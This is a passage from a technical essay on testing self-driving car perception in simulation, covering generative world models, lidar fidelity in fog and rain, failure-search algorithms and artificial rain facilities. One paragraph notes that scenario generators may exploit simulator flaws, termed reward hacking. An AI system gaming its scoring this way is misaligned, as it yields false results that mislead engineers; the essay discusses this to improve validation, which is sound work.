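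Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) also generates views from several cameras and lets users control the weather, the other road users and the car's own motion. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described the company's simulator in an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*. The simulator generates video for eight cameras at once and can run for several minutes. Tesla uses it to replay old failures with new software and to make a vehicle cut across the car's path. Elluswamy argued that such a model is cheap to train because it can learn from any driving, good or bad. He gave no accuracy figures.

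The strongest published evidence about lidar comes from Baidu. *Apollo World* (2026), released in November, generates data for ten cameras and four lidars and compares the lidar with real scans of the same moments:

| System | Training | Sensors | Published check of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model | General video, then driving | Cameras and lidar | None |
| OmniDreams | General video, then driving | Cameras | Detector scores, ranking of four driving systems |
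| Tesla's simulator | Driving | Cameras | None |
| Apollo World | 55,000 half-minute driving scenes | Cameras and lidar | Lidar compared with real scans |

Other recent systems add features but do not resolve how accurate the generated scenes are. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) supplies generated scenes to Xiaomi's own driving software in closed-loop tests. According to Dobler's *BirdDreams* (2026), NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST have built a model in which traffic reacts to the car's manoeuvres.

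### Plausible pictures and correct measurements

Supporters of world models rightly point out that a model trained only on data from a company's own cars has almost no examples of floods, fires or escaped animals, however many miles those cars drive, while general video contains plenty. *HelloWorld* (2026) builds on this idea by adapting a general video model to generate seven camera views and lidar.

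This argument is fairly persuasive for cameras. People have filmed elephants from many angles and in many kinds of light, using cameras that work on the same principles as a car's. A generated elephant with slightly wrong wrinkles is probably realistic enough to test whether a car detects a large grey animal in the road. The argument is less persuasive for degraded cameras, because the flare in online videos comes from lenses other than the car's.

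Critics reply that a plausible picture is not necessarily a correct measurement. Koopman told Axios, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, concludes that these models generally provide evidence of plausibility, whereas a traditional simulator can check physical rules at every step. Only 45 of the 163 implementation papers it reviewed reported any sensor output beyond colour images.

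The objection is strongest for lidar. A colour video shows an elephant's rough shape, but not how much infrared laser light its skin reflects. The model has to estimate this from the cars, people and trees that the fleet has scanned. Suppose it generates returns as if the skin reflected 40 per cent of the light, but the true figure is 10 per cent. A lidar that can just detect a 90 per cent surface at 120 metres would detect the simulated elephant at 80 metres and the real one at only 40. The car would pass the test with 40 metres more warning than it would have on the road.

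Waymo's other examples raise similar problems. Many laser beams would pass through a real tumbleweed, but a model trained mostly on scans of solid objects might give it a solid surface. Flood water, like a wet road, should leave a gap or a mirror image in the scan. If the model fills the gap with ordinary road, the simulated scan will lack what makes a flood hard to perceive.

Only a comparison with real scans can test whether a model generalises well enough from the horses, hedges and puddles that the fleet has scanned. It may, because much of a lidar scan depends on shape and distance, and a moderate error in reflectivity matters little when the object is close.

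### An experiment that would separate them

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can measure the simulation-to-reality gap of a generative model, because it produces futures that no one has recorded. This is true of any single invented future, but researchers could still estimate the model's gap by hiding something real from it and having it generate what was hidden.

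Horses would be a suitable choice. Researchers would train three models:

| Model | General video | Driving data |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | With horses |
| Horses withheld | Yes | Without horses |
| Driving only | No | Without horses |

Researchers would then scan real horses on a closed road at several distances, and have each model generate the same scenes from the same layout. The comparison should cover only the lidar beams that hit the horse, measuring how many return, from what distance and how strongly. It should also record how far away the horse is when the car's detector first finds it. Repeated scans of the same horse would show how much real measurements vary.

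If supporters are right, the model trained without horses should perform almost as well as the full model and clearly better than the one trained only on driving. Critics would expect its pictures to look convincing but its lidar returns to be wrong. A mixed result is quite likely, with lidar returns that have the right shape but the wrong strength. The experiment would also have to cover other objects, since success with horses would not guarantee success with tumbleweeds.

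None of the companies above has published such an experiment, though Baidu's comparison comes closest. On 200 scenes the model had not seen, the generated scans scored 0.947 out of 1 for matching which beams returned an echo in the real scans. But these scenes came from Baidu's usual driving, and each clip began with a real frame. The score is also an average over every beam. A horse 40 metres away might account for 100 of 100,000 returns, so leaving it out would lower a perfect score by at most 0.0005. As an illustration only, *Apollo World* also shows the lidar losing returns from a wet road when the prompt specifies heavy rain, which is physically sensible.

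One of Baidu's results supports the critics more directly. Closed-loop testing needs a fast model, so the company made a faster version of its own. The faster version's output resembled real lidar data more closely overall, with a distance of 57 instead of 67. But it placed points less accurately, with an error of 0.33 metres instead of 0.28 when compared with the actual scans.

Most published scores for generated lidar would miss such a change. *DRUM* (2026), which adds realistic noise to simulated scans, warns that these scores measure the similarity of whole collections of scans, not the quality of each one. *UniDriveDreamer* (2026), which generates camera and lidar data, uses such scores in its comparison with other methods. The survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) examined individual scans and found that one generator left distant regions too empty and another filled in surfaces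 where a real sensor would have recorded nothing.

Running an ordinary detector on generated data is more informative than checking how closely the data resembles real data. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found that even attractive generated video could reduce the accuracy of detection or segmentation by 30 to 50 per cent. In *RadarGen*, a radar detector scored 0.48 on real data and 0.30 on generated data, although the generated points closely matched the real ones in shape and number. Newer models may do better.

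A high detector score can mislead too. *LiDARCrafter* (2025) runs a trained detector on its generated objects and counts confident detections as successes. A generator that produced only ideal cars with no missing points would score very well, but it would make detection easier in simulation than on real roads. For the simulation to be realistic, the detector has to find generated and real objects at the same distances and miss both beyond that.

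How a generated world responds to the car's actions should be tested separately from how realistic it looks. Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving world models, Vista and Epona, and found that the model with the better-looking video followed the car's commanded actions less well. They trace poor action-following in general to the training data, in which human drivers rarely swerve or brake as hard as they can. A rare event is likely to make a self-driving car swerve or brake that hard, so the model may have to predict an unfamiliar object and an unfamiliar manoeuvre at once.

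## Searching a simulator for perception failures

Suppose a test scene has ten factors, such as fog density, the height of the sun, dirt on the camera and the speed of the car ahead, and each has five levels. That gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible scenes. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) needed about 30 seconds to run one pedestrian scenario in CARLA. At that rate, one computer would take more than nine years to run every scene, and a developer would have to start again after each change to the software.

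One alternative is a short list of scenarios written by hand. The 3CSim collection by Čávojský and colleagues has 32 corner cases and nine weather presets, so a computer could run all 288 combinations in a few hours. But such a list contains only situations that somebody thought of. A search algorithm can find others, because it uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one.

### Three different aims

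*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three aims. Let x be everything that varies in a run, such as the weather and the noise in each lidar scan, and p(x) its probability on the road.

- Falsification looks for any x that makes the car fail.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing x with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation adds up p(x) over every failing x.

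Falsification, most-likely failure analysis and failure probability estimation can give very different impressions of the same car. Suppose a car fails in dense fog with a low sun, which occurs in one drive out of a million, and in light fog at dusk, which occurs in one out of 10,000. It also fails in 20 other conditions, each of which occurs in one drive out of 20,000. Falsification might find only the dense fog, which would make failures look extremely rare. Most-likely failure analysis would find the light fog at dusk. Failure probability estimation would show that the car fails in about 11 drives out of 10,000, with light fog at dusk causing less than a tenth of those failures.

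*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that the third aim covers the other two, because an algorithm that maps all failures can also pick out individual ones and rank them. However, the map requires a trustworthy p(x), which falsification does not.

### Finding any failure

Evolutionary search works like FADE's genetic algorithm for sensor faults. It keeps the scenarios that come closest to a collision, then combines and varies them. *SimFusion* starts with 20 random versions of a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses the road. The versions differ in the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to walk. With CARLA alone, this search found an average of 76 failures in three hours.

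Sorokin and colleagues then added a faster simulator, which skips perception and gives the driving software the true positions of objects. They trained a classifier to predict when the fast and detailed simulators would agree on a pass or a failure, and used the fast one in those cases. In the same three hours, the search now found an average of 247 failures, all of which also occurred in CARLA. Across three types of scenario and two driving systems, it found 2.1 times as many failures as a search using only the detailed simulator.

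The simpler simulator was a poor substitute for CARLA on its own. In 592 scenarios run in both, the simulators agreed mostly on passes, and only 1.7 per cent of scenarios failed in both. For one of the driving systems, Autoware Mini, the simpler simulator reproduced only 11 per cent of the failures seen in CARLA. The classifier also made mistakes. When the researchers reran in CARLA a sample of pedestrian scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator, 20 per cent failed.

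Bayesian search instead builds a statistical model of the results so far. The model, often a Gaussian process, predicts the score of each untested setting from similar settings and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this method to map the conditions in which three camera detectors work. They added fog, rain and darkness to the KITTI images at nine levels each, for 729 combinations. A combination passed if the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 0.65.

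For each untested combination, the model gives a probability p that the detector passes. The uncertainty, p(1 − p), is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.05 when p is 0.95. The algorithm next runs the test with the largest expected reduction in total uncertainty. It needed about 69 tests on average instead of 729. In 188 of 190 trials, the finished map misclassified at most 5 per cent of the passing combinations and 5 per cent of the failing ones. In the other two trials, only six and thirteen combinations failed, and each map missed one of those failures.

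The maps also differed between detectors. In moderately dense fog and the lowest light, the detector with the best score on clear images was the only one of the three to fail. When the researchers used one detector's map to predict another's results, the share of wrong predictions rose from 1 to 34.5 per cent.

### Finding the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. Engineers first used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted it to a car with noisy sensors at a pedestrian crossing.

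At each time step, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance a, which has probability p(a), and receives a reward:

- log p(a) if the run continues;
- 0 if the system fails;
- −α, a large penalty, if the run ends without a failure.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the disturbances are independent, the most probable sequence that ends in a failure has the highest total reward. Two disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 each score −4.6 in total, while one with a probability of 0.001 scores −6.9, so the pair has the higher reward.

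*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to lidar perception. In a first trial, each lidar point on one vehicle had a 10 per cent chance of disappearing. Each extra lost point made a sequence nine times less probable, so the most likely failure was the one with the fewest lost points. The search found that losing 15 points at one moment made the vehicle appear to face the wrong way, and the software predicted that it would drive in the opposite direction. For comparison, the researchers used an attack that removes the points a detector relies on most. It deleted 112 points and hid the vehicle completely.

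They then added rain from the LISA model to 123 clear scenes from nuScenes. In rain of 20 to 40 millimetres an hour, adaptive stress testing found failures in 51 per cent of the scenes, compared with 25 per cent for random search. The attack found failures in 69 per cent, but it removed far more points from the vehicles than rain is likely to. In one failure that adaptive stress testing found, rain made a vehicle driving straight ahead seem to turn into the car's lane, which could have caused needless hard braking.

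These failures are likely under the rain model, but not necessarily in real rain. The search chose among three rain rates, and its probabilities apparently covered how the drops scatter light at each rate but not how often each rate occurs. In earlier tests by Kilic and colleagues, LISA's simulated rain also worsened detection more than real rain did.

Another weakness is that the most likely failure may be one that no car could avoid, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out two metres ahead. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to produce such cases and to rediscover the same type of failure. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

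### Estimating how often failures occur

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to sample conditions at random, as often as they occur on the road, and count the failures. This is slow because failures are rare, which also makes road testing slow. According to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), estimating a probability of one in 1,000 with a relative error of 1 per cent takes ten million runs.

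Importance sampling draws the dangerous conditions more often and corrects for this afterwards. If the test draws x with probability q(x) instead of p(x), the estimated failure probability after N runs is

P = (1/N) · Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run.

Suppose dense fog is present 1 per cent of the time, but an engineer puts it in half of 1,000 runs. Each foggy run has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each clear run has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 50 of the 500 foggy runs fail and none of the clear ones do, the estimate is

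P = (50 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) / 1,000 = 0.001.

The car fails in one run out of 1,000, although 5 per cent of the simulated runs failed. With plain random sampling, only about ten of the 1,000 runs would have been foggy, and on average one would have failed.

The estimate also depends heavily on the clear runs. A single failure among them would have counted as much as 99 failures in fog and would have tripled the estimate. With no failures in 500 clear runs, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate in clear air is below about 0.6 per cent, so the true rate there could still be almost six times the overall estimate. An engineer who samples too little ordinary driving can measure the failure rate in fog precisely and still be very uncertain about the car's overall failure rate.

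When many factors vary, nobody knows in advance which conditions to favour. Adaptive importance sampling starts with a guess and repeatedly shifts the sampling distribution q towards the runs that came closest to failing. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used this method to test a complete driving system on a simulated highway, and it was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) combines the method with a perception error model to test automated braking. An error model suits adaptive importance sampling because it gives the probability of each error explicitly.

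Adaptive splitting breaks a rare failure into less rare steps. Suppose 10 per cent of runs bring the car within 10 metres of an obstacle, 10 per cent of those bring it within 5 metres, and 10 per cent of those end in a collision. The probability of a collision is then 0.1³, or one in 1,000, and the simulator can estimate the probability of each step separately. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), this method outperformed plain sampling and importance sampling in simulations with perception errors.

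### The 2024 search in simulated fog

CARLA normally draws fog for the camera but leaves the lidar unaffected, so a search in CARLA can miss the failures that fog causes in lidar. In 2024, Li, Wu and colleagues searched for failures in CARLA using their own model of how fog affects lidar, which they derived from physical laws. They did not build similar models for the camera or for other weather.

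They first tested three end-to-end driving systems that combine cameras and lidar, with ten runs of each of eight fixed scenarios. These are the percentages of runs that passed:

| Driving system | Clear air | 50 m visibility, CARLA's own lidar | 50 m visibility, fog in the lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 82.5 | 76.3 | 50.0 |
| TransFuser | 77.5 | 68.8 | 45.0 |
| TF++ | 71.3 | 57.5 | 41.3 |

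They then searched for crashes and other failures of Apollo, with visibility fixed at 30 metres. The search could add a road user, change its type or speed, move the sun, or put water on the road. It tried to minimise

O = −(c₁ · (n_false + n_missed + n_fog) / n + c₂ / d),

where n is the number of frames in the run, n_false and n_missed count the false and missed detections, and d is the smallest distance to another road user. The term n_fog counts the frames in which a road user is inside the ring of false points that fog creates around the car. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the balance between perception errors and closeness.

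The search method, simulated annealing, always accepts a change that lowers O and accepts one that raises O by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls during the search. This lets the search leave a dead end early on, but later it accepts little except improvements. In one case, the search started with an uneventful right turn in fog. It added a vehicle ahead, changed noon to night, slowed the vehicle ahead and then replaced it with a smaller one, which Apollo hit.

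In 100 runs, the search found about four times as many corner cases as DriveFuzz, an earlier search tool, in the same fog. The researchers averaged three rounds and checked each case by hand. However, DriveFuzz cannot change the type of vehicle, and the new search started from five causes of failure that the researchers had already identified in simulated fog:

- The car approaches a slower vehicle, which then enters the ring of false points. The detector loses the vehicle, and the car speeds up and hits it.
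- Reflections from standing water make perception report an obstacle, so the car refuses to move. This is more likely at night.
- Fog hides small road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, from the lidar.
- False points overlap with tall vehicles and hide them.
- On a slope, the false points gather on the uphill side, so they are in front of a car that is driving up.

The fourfold increase therefore comes from this prior knowledge as well as the search method. The explanation for tall vehicles is also partly doubtful. The researchers place the false points 4.5 to 4.7 metres above the ground and say this height matches fire engines and SUVs, but an SUV is less than half that height.

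### Search with language models and generators

Language models can write scenarios from descriptions. *SG-CADVLM* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to turn crash reports into simulations. It produced critical or high-risk scenarios 88.1 per cent of the time, compared with 31.2 per cent for earlier methods. But crash reports are a better guide to which situations are hard for people than to which ones cause a lidar to fail.

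*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the driving software's own failures to generate new scenarios. Two crashes can get the same score even if the software recognised a vehicle too late in one and relied on an irrelevant part of the image in the other. *SPHINX* therefore records which parts of the image influenced the software, how uncertain its commands were and how abruptly they changed. A vision-language model uses this record to diagnose the weakness, and a language model then writes scenarios that target it. Driving systems retrained on these scenarios became more robust than those retrained with existing methods. This suggests that the diagnoses were useful, although it does not show that each one was correct.

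Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, search for failures by keeping the pixels of a real car and having a diffusion model paint new surroundings, such as fog, glare or a dust storm. At each step, they adjust the image in the direction that most increases the detector's error. Of the generated images, 6.58 per cent caused a detection failure, which would be five of the 76 images in their analysis. They conclude that the images that caused failures are not highly unrealistic, because they resembled the original photograph about as much as the other generated images did. This is weak evidence, since all the generated images could be unrealistic in the same way.

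### When a search finds errors in the simulator

A search that maximises failures will also find scenes in which the simulator is wrong. Suppose a car would really fail in 10 of 10,000 scenes, and the simulator reproduces all 10 failures but also reports false ones in 0.5 per cent of the other scenes, or about 50. The simulator is correct for 99.5 per cent of scenes, yet five out of six failures found by a thorough search are false alarms. A stronger search algorithm makes this worse if false failures are easier to find than real ones. Do and colleagues warn that scenario generators may exploit such flaws, a problem known as reward hacking.

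The 2024 fog search is vulnerable to this. Its lidar model always keeps the strongest echo, but some real lidars may filter out echoes from fog. Three of the five causes depend on the resulting false points, and the search scores higher when it steers road users into them. When Li, Wu and colleagues tried Autoware, another driving system, it detected the false points as obstacles whenever visibility was below 100 metres, so they stopped testing it. Only measurements in real fog could show whether Autoware is really unusable in such conditions or the simulated lidar produces too many false points.

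Timing can also create false failures. If a simulator runs more slowly than real time while the driving software follows the computer's clock, the software sends commands too often for the simulated car. Li, Wu and colleagues fixed this by giving Apollo the simulator's time whenever it tried to read the computer's clock.

A search can also miss real failures because the simulator leaves out their cause. If the simulator doesn't model spray from lorries, no search can find a failure that spray causes, however long it runs. These missed failures are harder to notice than false alarms, which give engineers a scene to check.

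Errors in the sensor model and in the assumed frequency of each condition carry over into the estimated failure rate. Running more simulations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct these errors. In the worked example, the estimate was one failure in 1,000 runs. If fog is actually present 2 per cent of the time, and the car fails in 30 per cent of real foggy drives instead of 10 per cent, fog alone causes six failures in 1,000.

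The assumed frequency is easier to correct than the sensor model. An engineer can change the weights and recalculate the estimate without rerunning any simulations, which also makes it possible to report a range for different climates. Correcting an error in the sensor model requires new measurements and usually new runs.

### Limits, second simulators and replays

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the central difficulty as finding scenarios that expose failures but could still occur. The simplest remedy is to limit the search to plausible conditions. Li, Cao and colleagues, for example, did not let rain and snow fall together but did allow rain on snowy ground. Adaptive stress testing allows improbable disturbances but lowers the reward for them. Limits based on past records could exclude a record-breaking storm, the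 kind of event the search is meant to find. They also don't help when a plausible scene produces a wrong sensor signal.

Searching across several simulators removes some of those errors. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran each road in two simulators and favoured roads on which a lane-keeping system failed in both. On average, 70 per cent of the failures from this search were valid, meaning they did not depend on the simulator, compared with 47 per cent for searches in one simulator. The percentage depended heavily on which simulators were paired, and it also varied between lane-keeping systems. With one pair, 99 and 98 per cent of failures were valid for two of the systems, but only 25 per cent were valid for the third.

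Simulators can share an error, so a failure that appears in two of them might still not happen on the road. For example, two lidar models that both keep the strongest echo would produce the same false points. Requiring simulators to agree can also discard a real failure that only the more detailed one reproduces. In the *SimFusion* comparison, this requirement would have discarded most of the failures in CARLA.

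The remaining remedy is to recreate the simulated failures on a track or in a fog chamber, using real sensors. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), failures from rendered scenes of a car's interior largely recurred in physical tests, but road scenes in bad weather are much harder to reproduce. Track time is expensive, so engineers could group similar failures, as Sorokin and colleagues did to measure variety, and replay one from each group. They should also replay some randomly chosen scenes that the car passed in simulation. The FADE trials on a real car did not include such scenes.

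## What it takes for a simulated edge case to be faithful

Engineers can check whether a particular simulated failure is real by replaying it on a track. Many scenes can't be replayed, and for those engineers have to decide whether to trust the simulator, which can be accurate in one respect and badly wrong in another.

### Fidelity, realism and validity

Fidelity is how accurately a model reproduces selected properties of what it models, such as the strength of a lidar echo. Realism is a looser term for how closely the result resembles the real thing. Validity is whether a simulation is accurate enough for the conclusion drawn from it. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that finding failures, comparing software versions, deciding whether a car passes and estimating risk each require different evidence.

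A simulator might let camera-based software detect pedestrians from 20 per cent farther away than it can on the road. One version of the software might detect them at 50 metres on the road and 60 in simulation, and another at 40 and 48. The simulator ranks the two versions correctly, so it is valid for choosing between them. But if the car needs 45 metres to stop, the second version passes in simulation and fails on the road.

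How realistic a simulated scene looks is a poor guide to whether it is a valid test. For example, a graphics engine might render a realistic street at night but lighten the shadows for the viewer, so that the detector finds a pedestrian in a dark coat whom it would miss on a real road. A flat grey figure on a flat grey road could reproduce the miss if its brightness and noise were right. It could also produce a miss for the wrong reason, because a detector trained on photographs may not recognise a flat figure. Engineers can check this by brightening the crude scene. If the detector then finds the figure, darkness caused the miss.

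Similarly, detectors trained on the simulated fog that people preferred in Mohamed and Huang's comparisons did not score significantly better than detectors trained on unnaturally tinted fog. Mohamed and Huang suggest that people judge overall colour and consistency, while detectors mainly learn the features of objects. As in other training experiments, the scores do not show which simulated fog makes a detector fail where real fog would.

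### From a wrong signal to a wrong result

An error in a simulated signal matters to a test only if it changes what the car does enough to change the result. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs about 35 metres to stop. Its simulated lidar detects a stationary vehicle 5 metres earlier than the real lidar would. If the real lidar detects the vehicle at 60 metres and the simulated one at 65, the car stops in time both in simulation and on the road. If the distances are 32 and 37 metres, the car stops in time in simulation, but on the road it hits the vehicle at about 6 metres per second.

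The second case is an example of false confidence, a pass in simulation where the real system would fail. If the simulated lidar had instead detected the vehicle 5 metres too late, the result could have been a false alarm, a failure in simulation that does not occur in reality. To measure how often each happens, engineers have to run the same tests both ways. These are invented results for 200 such pairs:

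| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 170 | 6 (false confidence) |
| Fails in simulation | 10 (false alarms) | 14 |

The simulator agrees with reality in 92 per cent of the tests but misses 6 of the 20 real failures, or 30 per cent. Adding 800 easy tests that the car passes both in simulation and in reality would raise the agreement to 98.4 per cent without revealing any more failures. This is a good reason to publish all four numbers and to separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark, as Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend.

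Few researchers trace an error all the way from sensing to safety outcomes. Of the 235 studies in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 61 measured differences in at least two of four areas: sensing and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes. Only three covered all four, and even that does not prove that a difference in one area caused a difference in another. Real tests also vary from run to run. If a real car stops in eight runs out of ten, a simulator that predicts a stop will disagree with the other two because of this variation alone, so engineers need to repeat the real test before they attribute a mismatch to the simulator.

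### The missing reference

Rare conditions create a difficulty that better software alone can't remove:

1. To check a model of a condition, engineers need real measurements of that condition.
2. Edge cases are the conditions with the fewest measurements.
3. Engineers therefore check their models in mild conditions and extrapolate to severe ones.

Rain records support the second premise. Xia and colleagues measured the size and speed of raindrops outdoors in Zhengzhou, China, for a year. None of their more than 10,000 one-minute rain samples, and none of their 728 recordings of how real rain affects car sensors, came from rain heavier than 20 millimetres an hour. The downpour at the British test site fell at more than five times that rate.

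The premise is weaker for hard conditions that are common, such as a low sun or a dirty lens, which a team could record in an afternoon. But a common condition can be part of a rare combination, and bad weather is difficult to measure even when it occurs. TechWorks' *Weather measurements for the winter test campaign* describes large uncertainties in the instruments and weather that varied widely over short periods and within small test sites.

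There are three replies to the argument, and each removes part of the difficulty.

The first objection is that physical laws extrapolate. If engineers have confirmed the lidar equation in light fog, they can calculate what happens in dense fog, so the first premise is too strict. The equation does extrapolate, but small errors in its inputs have larger effects in denser fog. If a model sets the extinction coefficient, α, 10 per cent too low, the predicted echo from a target 50 metres away is about 16 per cent too strong in fog with 200 metres of visibility, which a team could easily overlook. With 50 metres of visibility, the same error makes the echo 82 per cent too strong.

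A sensor may also behave differently outside the range of conditions that engineers have checked. *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars* (Montalban, Reymann and colleagues, 2021) reports how many points five lidars returned from a board 23 metres away in artificial fog. The AEye lidar returned as many points as in clear air whenever visibility was at least 50 metres. At 40 metres it returned 60 per cent as many, and below 30 metres it did not detect the board. An engineer who counted points only in the lighter fog would have seen no decline to extrapolate. Echo strength might have revealed the problem earlier, since echoes from three of the other lidars were already about 80 per cent weaker when visibility fell to 80 metres. But the Velodyne lidar reported stronger echoes from the board in denser fog. The lidar equation predicts weaker ones, so the lidar's internal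 processing may be responsible.

Engineers can also check the parts of a rare condition separately. They may never record a car with a wet lidar cover in dense fog, but they can measure the wet cover in a laboratory and the fog on an ordinary foggy morning. If the film of water lets through a quarter of the signal and the fog lets through 22 per cent, multiplying the two gives about 5.5 per cent for both together. This method fails when one effect changes another, as when dirt on a lens scatters low sunlight over the image, or when bright fog makes a camera shorten its exposure and darken everything else.

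There is also no accepted way to judge a simulator from its parts. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) examines five frameworks for assessing simulation models and finds that all were designed for a single model. Extending them to several connected models remains unsolved. The frameworks also depend largely on what a model's maker reports about it, which is a weakness when a car company buys its sensor models from a supplier.

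The second reply is even weaker for learned detectors, because engineers can check only the properties they have thought of. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists lighting, texture, object shape and unfamiliar background objects among the details that affect whether a detector trained on synthetic images works on real ones. For instance, a detector might have learned to find cars in rain partly by the reflection of their tail lights on the road. A simulator that rendered raindrops perfectly but left the road dry would then give the wrong result, even though everything engineers had checked was correct.

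The third reply is that engineers can manufacture the missing weather. A rain facility in Tsukuba, Japan, described in *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021), produces 15 to 300 millimetres of rain an hour, and the top of that range is far beyond anything in the Zhengzhou record. This is the strongest reply because such facilities can supply real sensor data in extreme conditions on demand. But only three of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed used a weather chamber. The approach also works only if the manufactured weather is sufficiently like natural weather.

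### How artificial rain differs from real rain

CARISSMA, an outdoor test track in Germany, and PAVIN, an indoor chamber in France, are two of the main European facilities for testing car sensors in rain. The European research project ROADVIEW measured the rain at both and compared it with the nominal rate, the one the operators had set. Xia and colleagues report the results, in millimetres an hour:

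| Facility | Nominal | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

Two teams could both report a test at 50 millimetres of rain an hour when one had a quarter more rain than the other. No single correction factor would fix this, because the error varies with the setting and changes sign.

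The equipment used to simulate rain can introduce errors. According to *Rain Validation*, the project's own account, the rain at CARISSMA came from garden sprinklers. A rotating sprinkler delivered 6.88 litres a minute over a semicircle with a radius of 9 metres, which averages only about 3 millimetres an hour. Heavier rain therefore required many overlapping sprinklers, and the overlap varied from place to place. Heavier rain also covered less of the track, extending for 112 metres at the 10-millimetre setting and 56 metres at the 25-millimetre setting. At the 50-millimetre setting, the team removed the standard sprinklers beyond 28 metres. Such a track is least suited to testing how well a lidar detects distant objects in the heaviest rain, where that test matters most.

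Xia and colleagues mapped the unevenness at another, unnamed facility. Using its "drizzle" setting, they measured the rain at 45 points under three nozzles, in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. The rain averaged 15.8 millimetres an hour along one lengthwise line and 6.4 along another, less than 2.4 metres away. The rate also varied along each line, so a car would drive through constantly changing rain.

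In real rain, larger drops fall faster, and heavier rain contains more of them. The artificial rain at PAVIN contained many small, slow drops at every setting. Drop size and speed rose together roughly as in nature in some places but were almost unrelated in others. Xia and colleagues suspect that the nozzles broke the water into too fine a spray. Another cause is the short fall, since the nozzles were only about 2.1 metres above the ground. Even at a test road in Virginia where water falls from 10 metres, the drops do not reach their natural speed, according to the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Weather Characterization* (2025).

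This affects sensors because the rainfall rate measures how much water lands, whereas a lidar beam meets the water that is in the air. Suppose all the drops have diameter d and speed v. The number of drops in a cubic metre is then proportional to R/(d³v), where R is the rainfall rate, and each drop blocks an area proportional to d². The loss of light per metre is therefore

α ∝ R / (d · v).

At the same rainfall rate, drops 0.6 millimetres wide falling at 1 metre per second weaken a beam about 20 times as much as drops 2 millimetres wide falling at 6.5 metres per second.

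The formula helps to explain a strange result from PAVIN. Montalban and colleagues tested their five lidars there at nominal rates of 20 to 120 millimetres an hour, again with the board 23 metres away. These are the approximate shares of points that each lidar returned, compared with clear air:

| Lidar | 20 mm/h | 90 mm/h | 120 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne | 80% | Below 20% | 100% |
| Ouster | 40% | 10% | 100% |
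| Cepton | Almost 100% | Below 30% | 100% |
| Livox | Below 30% | Almost 70% | 30% |
| AEye | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Three lidars stopped detecting most of the board in rain of 90 millimetres an hour but detected all of it again at 120. The echoes were still weak, with the Velodyne's at half their clear-air strength and the Ouster's at a quarter. Two lidars also returned far fewer points at 20 millimetres an hour than at 30.

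Montalban and colleagues attribute this to the nozzles. The chamber had three rows of them, and the operators used different rows for different rain rates. For 20 millimetres an hour, they used only the first row, which filled the air with fine droplets much like fog. They used the second row for 30 to 80, the first and second together for 90, and the first and third together for 120. The third row seemed to run at low pressure and made larger drops. The size and speed of the drops looked most natural at 30 and 120, where most of the lidars lost few or no points.

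Unnatural rain can therefore degrade a lidar's performance more than natural rain of the same nominal rate. A developer who fitted a lidar model to the 90-millimetre setting would probably make simulated rain too harmful, causing false alarms. One who fitted it to the Livox alone would conclude that lidar works well at 90 millimetres and badly at 120, the reverse of the results for the Velodyne, Ouster and Cepton. Montalban and colleagues also kept water off the lidars' covers, so the results show only the effect of rain in the air.

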